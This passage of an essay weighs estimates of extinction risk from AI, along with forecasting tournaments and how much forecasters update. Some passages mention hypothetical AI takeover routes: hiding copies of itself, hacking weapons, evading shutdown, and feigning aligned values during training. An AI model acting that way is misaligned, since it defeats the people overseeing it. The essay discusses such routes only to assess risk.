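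The safety case did have a flaw, because it relied on the earth and other bodies having survived a vast number of cosmic-ray collisions. Nobody is around to observe a planet that did not survive, so people would see a record of survival even if such disasters were common. Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw removed a reason for confidence, but it was never evidence that the collider was dangerous.

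Independent arguments for safety can reduce the risk that comes from possible flaws in any one of them. Physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would not swallow the earth, and all three would have to fail for there to be any danger. The first is that the black holes should evaporate at once. The second is that if they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, in which case we would already know they were harmless from the ones that cosmic rays make. The third is that even if both of these claims were wrong, any black hole able to consume the earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

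The formula works equally well for an argument that the risk is high. Suppose a forecaster hears an argument for a 50% risk of extinction from AI, thinks it 30% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 2% without it. The overall estimate should be

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 16%.

| Trust in the argument for 50% | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 7% |
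| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0% | 2% |

Distrust of the argument alone cannot lower this forecaster's estimate below 2%. To go lower, the forecaster would need evidence of safety or a reason to think that 2% was too high from the start. The table also shows that someone can be 90% sure that an argument for doom fails and still have to put the risk at about 7%. A sceptic may fairly answer that the argument deserves 1% trust rather than 10%, but would have to defend that figure by addressing the argument's contents.

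Nearly all the risk in the collider example comes from cases in which the argument is flawed, whereas nearly all the risk in the AI example comes from cases in which it is sound. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for flaws raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate rests on an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is flawed, the estimate should fall to about 92%.

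### Does not knowing mean it will be fine?

The economist Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommends "radical agnosticism" about the effects of AI. He argues that nobody at the start of printing, or of the age of fossil fuels, had much idea what would follow. He concludes that every specific scenario is unlikely, that extinction is a "distant possibility" like all the others, and that we should go ahead with AI.

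In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would take that as a reason to relax.

Alexander considers three ways to defend the inference. The first is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we need strong evidence before we expect AI to do it. This argument depends on what we compare AI with. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By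 that method, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by listing more harmless reasons for its visit. The third is to treat any unproven danger as having a probability of zero. Alexander writes that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to give a statement a probability of 50%. This has the same weakness as counting scenarios. If we know nothing about AI, then "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" each get 50%, but they can't all be that likely, because no two can happen together. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular estimate, high or low. Alexander's actual estimate is 33%, which he says comes from having thought about the question a lot.

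The charge of fallacy applies better to Cowen's estimate than to his policy. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it, which Alexander's post does not mention. He argues for going ahead because staying put is not a safe option, since the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and because a pause might hand the lead to China. That argument could be right even if the risk of extinction were 20%, so it doesn't show that the risk is small.

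Ignorance may still be a reason to act. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell gives what he calls an ultra-minimal argument for concern:

1. People will build superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that they do so within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would long survive it.
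3. Even if progress is gradual, people could slowly lose their power.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions, and leaves open which ones.

Someone can accept every premise of Chappell's argument and still hold a low estimate of the risk. If the chance of superintelligence within a decade is 1%, and the chance that it kills everyone is 10%, the risk for that decade is 0.1%. Chappell is answering people who won't discuss the subject at all, and a 0.1% risk may be enough to answer them. One commenter objected that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully research a technology that does not exist. Those are objections to spending money on the problem, and the risk could be large even if both were correct.

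### Can anyone justify these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts what people can do owes those people an explanation, and they argue that no forecaster can provide one.

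A forecaster might estimate a risk from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

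A forecaster might instead reason from a reliable model, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, while physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would keep control of AGI.

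That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster could defend a judgement by pointing to a good record on other questions, but such a record is weak evidence of how well someone judges rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring rule, and a trillion with another rule.

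This last point is weaker against the most alarming estimates. By the essay's formula, if the second forecaster never went below 10%, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough under the first rule. Most people make fewer than that, but a habit of turning tiny risks into 10% risks would still be far easier to detect than one of turning them into 1% risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and then spend their time among others who believe the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring rules is less persuasive. They expect a forecaster with a wide range of possible estimates to report one near the top, because some rules impose an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. But they concede in a footnote that the rules reward reporting the average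 of the range. That average may be well above the middle of the range, but it is also the right figure to use in a decision, as with the passenger whose bus depends on a coin toss.

They acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and set them aside because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a sound rule for legislators, but an estimator who followed it would check only for errors that make the risk look too large, and would end up with an estimate that was too low.

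If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, officials have no better grounds for believing in a risk of 0.01% than in one of 10%. They recommend rejecting restrictions on AI development and choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked why governments should not choose policies that also help if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently expect restrictions to increase existential risk. That is another forecast about an unprecedented event, although they promise to defend it in a later essay.

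Cowen, Chappell, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how worried to be, but all of them could accept some alignment research, since it is cheap and would be useful even if nothing threatened humanity. Their disagreement matters most for expensive measures such as a moratorium, because the case for these depends heavily on whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%. Ignorance about the risk is not a reason to prefer either figure.

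### Gaps in the case for high risk

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that most of those goals will be disastrous for people, and that the systems will be powerful enough to achieve them. Grace works at AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers.

On goals, she objects that the word covers very different machines. A machine that pursued one aim with perfect consistency would try to control anything that might help. But a household robot could tidy up reliably by following many rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north", and never look for new ways to tidy houses. Businesses might prefer the second kind if the first kept causing them trouble. On values, she observes that software trained on photographs produces convincing faces and rarely leaves out the nose, so AI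 might learn human values about as well. On power, she argues that people dominate other species because they share and accumulate discoveries. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, so an AI somewhat cleverer than one person should not be able to match it alone.

These doubts are of different kinds. The success with faces is weak evidence of safety. It is more likely if training tends to give AI the aims we want, but an AI that only pretended to share our values, a possibility Grace raises, would also perform well in training. The Manhattan Project point is evidence against one scenario, a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman system. As Grace says, it does not rule out great achievements by many AI systems together, and her best guess is that AI would coordinate better than people do.

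The point about goals identifies a gap in an argument, since companies could build useful systems without zealous aims. It doesn't show that they will build only those. In August 2022, Grace described a future in which most demand was for tools that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. AI companies have since put great effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so the gap looks smaller than it did.

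Grace writes that a gap in the argument for AI risk is "not necessarily unfillable" and that she may even expect someone to fill it. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers her points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Anyone who agrees should return to the estimate they held before reading her list, adjusted only for any evidence they learned from it.

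Another doubt concerns the number of routes to disaster. Worried forecasters point out that an AI could try many plans, but people also have many defences, such as noticing the preparations, cutting off the power, refusing to supply materials, or fighting. A single obstacle, such as the need for a well-equipped laboratory, might block several plans at once, in which case a longer list of plans adds less risk than it seems to. But the AI needs only one plan that gets past every defence, so counting plans and defences isn't enough. A forecaster also has to ask which defences would still work against an AI that had already overcome the others.

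Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the background assumptions of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many defined AI by comparing it with people, and that some assumed machines would become conscious. Almost none discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics that any future AI depends on. Many papers gave probabilities or dates, which Bareis and colleagues say can make the papers' writers seem more authoritative than they should.

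These are mostly flaws in arguments for high risk, and they should reduce a forecaster's trust in a paper that has them. They affect some papers much more than others. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, does not require AI to be conscious. The review also covered only articles in two academic databases, although it notes that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The missing background could change an estimate in either direction. A shortage of chips might delay dangerous systems, while competition might lead companies to cut corners.

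False precision can make a risk look small as well as large. Bareis and colleagues describe speculation in one of the papers that a certain type of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Any reason to distrust a speculative estimate of 20% because it is speculative applies to this estimate too.

### Human frailty and human checkpoints

Two popular arguments hold that the danger comes from human decisions, so human decisions can prevent it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out both as premises and conclusions.

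According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, and doing so would deal with the existential risk too. We therefore have little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues object that studying takeovers may be the best way to find out which failings matter. They also doubt that frailty explains every case, because several groups of scientists might each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender can call their lack of coordination a frailty, but if every mistake counts as frailty, the premise is no longer informative. People may also be unable to overcome their failings in time, especially if they get only one chance.

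Even if all its premises were true, this argument would establish the source of the risk but not its size. People have been careless and greedy throughout history, so a catastrophe that requires nothing more unusual than carelessness could be quite likely.

The checkpoints argument bears more on the estimate. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that could doom humanity is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

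Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, win over the public and hide copies of itself. The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading AI company joined in.

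Their case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. The definition doesn't establish how much such a system could achieve. Grace points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement, and that even a very clever planner may be unable to predict a chaotic world. Shutting down an AI that was only somewhat better than people might be feasible. So the later checkpoints are a reason for a lower estimate to the extent that one expects AI to spend a long time only moderately better than people.

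People may not use an opportunity to intervene. If they had a 50% chance of missing each of the five checkpoints, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing them all would be about 3%. But a common cause could make people miss several, just as a single fact about how hard AI is to control could make all four safeguards fail in the earlier example. Fear of falling behind a rival might lead a government to build the system, automate the economy, connect the weapons and hesitate to switch anything off.

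The checkpoints argument can also lead people to misread a low estimate. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading our way, the chance of being hit would be close to zero, but we would still need to do the deflecting. Likewise, someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% because they expect governments to act can't use that 1% as a reason for governments not to act.

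### When a low starting point is earned

When an argument is flawed, forecasters return to their starting point, or prior, so their estimate depends heavily on it. Some claims deserve a very low prior. Alexander assumes that a drug nobody has tested against cancer doesn't work, because most things don't cure cancer. That assumption rests on many untreated and unsuccessful cases, which the new drug resembles.

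A claim can also deserve a low prior because nothing connects the cause to the effect. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil, since any proof that it won't destroy the world might be flawed. They reply that dropping the pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it, because there is no plausible way it could. Critics of AI risk can't use this reply so easily. There are mechanisms by which AI could take over, though critics may find them far-fetched, and building a hostile superintelligence is more likely to end in takeover than not building one.

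The record of past inventions supports only a moderately low prior. For something that has never happened in a hundred trials, the simplest formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%. A lower estimate needs further support, such as an understanding of why the earlier inventions were harmless. The collider flaw also applies here, because nobody could have observed an invention that killed everyone, so the unbroken record is weaker evidence than it appears. The record is still some evidence, because if inventions often came close to killing everyone, history should contain several that killed most people.

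AI may also differ from earlier inventions in the way that matters, since none of them could make plans. Alexander's rival comparison, with earlier human species, is imperfect too, because those species did not design their successors, and some probably evolved into the next species rather than being killed off by it. A forecaster could reasonably give both comparisons some weight, but could not call an estimate based only on inventions neutral.

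The same dispute arises over when superintelligence will come. A sceptic in the discussion under Chappell's post started from a chance of far less than 1% in any given decade. The sceptic noted that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated hopes for Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, and a hundred years passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress, when some experts think it is close, than in a decade chosen at random. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been right to expect faster progress than usual and still have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle.

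Another commenter started from a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years. Dividing that evenly gives 2.5% per decade, and cutting it to a fifth for the coming decade leaves 0.5%. So even a deliberately cautious calculation can produce a number that isn't negligible. But the result depends on the starting estimate, and the same calculation starting from 1% per century would give 0.02%.

Low priors are easier to justify for detailed claims than for broad ones. Carlsmith's distrust of detailed predictions is a fair reason to start with a low estimate for his own scenario, but a weaker reason to start low on the claim that AI somehow causes extinction, because that claim also covers every other route.

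### Counting the same doubt twice

*In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* is an online essay by someone who considers AI the most serious existential risk but wishes people spent more time on their doubts about it. Collecting doubts is worthwhile, but a long list can mislead readers if they lower their risk estimate once for each item.

Four of Grace's doubts about power overlap, because each makes it less likely that AI would far outclass people. She argues that human success comes from shared knowledge more than individual intelligence, that people with good AI tools may nearly match independent AI agents, that some tasks leave little room for improvement, and that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and thinks each point, taken alone, would halve the odds of extinction. Halving the odds four times lowers the estimate to 1.5%.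 If all four were the same point, the forecaster should halve the odds only once, which gives 11%. The right estimate is probably somewhere in between. To find it, the forecaster has to take the points in order and ask how much each would lower the odds for someone who already accepted the ones before it.

A doubt can also be counted twice when two people apply it. Suppose an AI researcher privately thinks the risk is 20% but says 10%, to allow for the enthusiasm of colleagues. An official hears 10% and halves it for the same reason. Both acted reasonably, but the official's 5% discounts for enthusiasm twice. The researcher could have prevented this by giving both the 20% and the 10%.

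Lists of reasons for doubt often include "Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous" as a separate item. It shouldn't lower the estimate further if the forecaster has already given little weight to each argument for danger because it falls short of proof. A lack of evidence should lower the estimate only if the danger would have produced evidence by now. Most capable chatbots don't openly turn on their users, which counts against a prediction that all of them would, but much less against a prediction that only systems far more capable than people would cause trouble.

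Worried forecasters can make the same mistake in reverse. If ten scientists fear extinction because they all found the same book convincing, their agreement should count as little more than one argument. In the earlier example, an argument for a 50% risk, with a 30% chance of being sound, gave an estimate of 16%. A second, independent argument of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 26%, because there would then be a 51% chance that at least one was sound. If the second argument depended on the same doubtful premise as the first, the estimate should stay close to 16%.

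## Which forecasters have been closer so far, and do arguments move them?

Forecasters with different priors could come to agree if one side persuades the other or if events show whose forecasts are better. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have looked for both. In their studies, arguments have barely changed anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. Events have changed forecasts of how fast AI will progress, but that is a separate question from whether AI will cause human extinction.

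### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

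Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward a good forecast about 2100. For long-range questions the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored more for getting close. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
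|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', mostly because the two groups disagree about whether AI will cause mass death at all. They differ less on whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its estimate for the lesser catastrophe puts that chance at roughly 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The step from catastrophe to extinction, which the RAND team considered hardest, therefore accounts for little of the gap.

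Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because decades would pass before any result could embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

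Other explanations fit this evidence too. Anyone who expects danger only from superintelligence should give low risk estimates for the next few years and much higher ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's opinions is a different failing from misjudging AI. The superforecasters didn't change their estimates either, so if people were only seeking confirmation, both sides probably were.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to be less worried. In the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, although only five experts were in that group. If this skill carries over to predicting the distant future, this pattern is a reason to favour low estimates. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community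 whose members often discuss forecasts.

Superforecasters still thought AI deserved attention despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of argument

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that the stalemate arose because many participants had barely encountered the arguments for extinction by AI before. A couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, may not have been enough to absorb them. By then, the institute had run a follow-up that gave people far more time on AI alone.

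Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They argued online and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

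Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live under AI rule would not count, so the answers are closer to extinction estimates than to most people's p(doom).

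| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics did not clearly become more worried, since their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five raised their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error, and four lowered them. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. But three of those six said this was because governments and the public had started taking the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which many would still call an existential catastrophe. The organisers had also chosen people with extreme views, who would probably move a little towards the middle even without being persuaded.

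### Why the two sides disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the groups' disagreement. The groups might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might agree about the near future but disagree about what comes later. They might also see the world differently in ways that have little to do with AI.

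The researchers found moderate evidence that participants had engaged with each other's arguments. When asked for the other side's best arguments, participants gave answers that closely matched that side's own. Concerned participants could explain, for example, that sceptics think extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

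Nobody has tried, so there is no evidence that it wouldn't have, either. People can also summarise an argument correctly without seeing why others find it convincing. Every sceptic had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and ended it with an estimate below 1%, so the arguments had failed to persuade them once before.

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, the researchers and participants listed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They also drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's "conditional trees" project, in which researchers interviewed experts to find informative questions. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this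 a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would be slightly reassured if it didn't happen.

On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The researchers conclude that expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement.

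Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the crux seem weaker than it is. If METR did report such abilities and the concerned group stayed at 25%, the sceptics' tenfold increase, from 0.1% to 1%, would narrow the gap by less than one point, but it would cut the ratio between the two estimates from 250 to 25. The sceptics also couldn't consistently expect a large increase. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because then the present estimate should already be higher.

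For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be people they trusted changing their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. If the typical superforecaster from the tournament put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. This may be mere deference, but it may also be sensible, since well-informed people changing their minds suggests that they have learned something important.

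There was stronger evidence that the groups disagree about the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

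When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, the median chance of a very bad outcome from AI was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among sceptics. This question covered a far longer period than the earlier one, and it also included outcomes well short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The answers don't show how much each change contributed to the groups' near-agreement. Someone could answer 30% because they think AI might make many people miserable in the year 2700, while still thinking extinction very unlikely.

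Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of deeper differences in outlook. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. This finding rests on what participants wrote and said, so it is harder to check than the numerical findings.

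Public debates about AI divide people in a similar way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causation, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. More facts about today's systems will therefore do little to resolve the disagreement unless both sides agree in advance on what those facts would predict.

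### The record on questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three of the results were scores on standard tests of language models.

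| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

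Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, so the superforecasters' date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five.

Each result counts in favour of whichever group gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts' probabilities were about two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But the results probably share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the advantage is only about 2.5 to one. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so the record clearly favours the experts on the speed of AI progress, though by an uncertain margin.

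The superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change misled them about AI but made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

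Neither group forecast especially well. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

### New forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Superforecasters have since raised their estimate of AI's importance more than experts have. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025 and in April and May 2026, panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

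The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports these figures, also asked about AGI. Its strict definition requires an AI system on sale to the public to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% (half of 80%) by 2047.

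On one near-term measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. Superforecasters expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and experts by 2030. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes, so both groups may have been too cautious again.

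To make the AGI question possible to score, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will one day agree that AGI exists. So somebody who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. The blogger titotal described a worse problem with an earlier LEAP question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20%, not zero. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

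Worried forecasters have also revised their timelines, in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who have made several forecasts, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, as did nearly everyone else in the collection who revised their forecasts in those years. The post points out that people who update correctly should not be able to predict which way they will move next. These swings are a reason to distrust precise dates from either side.

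### From missed benchmarks to extinction

The risk of extinction by AGI is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Superforecasters' wrong forecasts about AI benchmarks bear mainly on the first chance, so they don't by themselves show that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction are wrong too.

After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The table compares these answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

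| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If extinction by AI requires AGI, the superforecasters' first two figures imply that they gave AGI by 2070 at most about a 23% chance. Their 2026 forecasts imply a chance between 40% and 80%. If they still put the risk of extinction at 1% given AGI by 2070, their overall estimate would rise to between 0.4% and 0.8%, or two to four times the old figure. This is a rough guide, because the two surveys defined AGI differently and the panels were not the same people. Even if the superforecasters were certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would rise only to 1%. The experts had also underestimated AI, and the same certainty would raise their estimate to 6%. It would then be six times the superforecasters'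 estimate, compared with nine times before.

The missed benchmarks could also change estimates of the chance that AGI kills everyone. If AGI comes in 2035 rather than 2065, people have less time to learn how to control it, and more years remain before 2100 for something to go wrong. The superforecasters' estimate tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, so they evidently thought the extra years mattered.

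Their errors may have come from a general assumption that the world changes slowly. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration relied on that assumption when they judged rapid extinction unlikely, so if it failed for AI progress, that is some reason to trust it less for extinction. But the two cases differ, because new software can spread within days, while killing everyone would still require reaching people in isolated places. The assumption also served superforecasters well on climate technology.

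Fast progress does not show that AI systems will want to harm anyone, or that people will fail to stop them. The collaboration's participants had said in advance that progress in mathematics would change their estimates little. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% if it did not. The corresponding figures for the concerned group were 20% and about 24%, so they would be slightly less worried if it happened. The groups' disagreement was not about mathematical ability, so a sceptic who has watched it improve can consistently keep a low estimate, unless their main reason was that AGI lay centuries away.

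The institute found that correlations between the tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy gives little help in deciding whom to believe. But this is a weak test, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and all the participants had been similarly accurate. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

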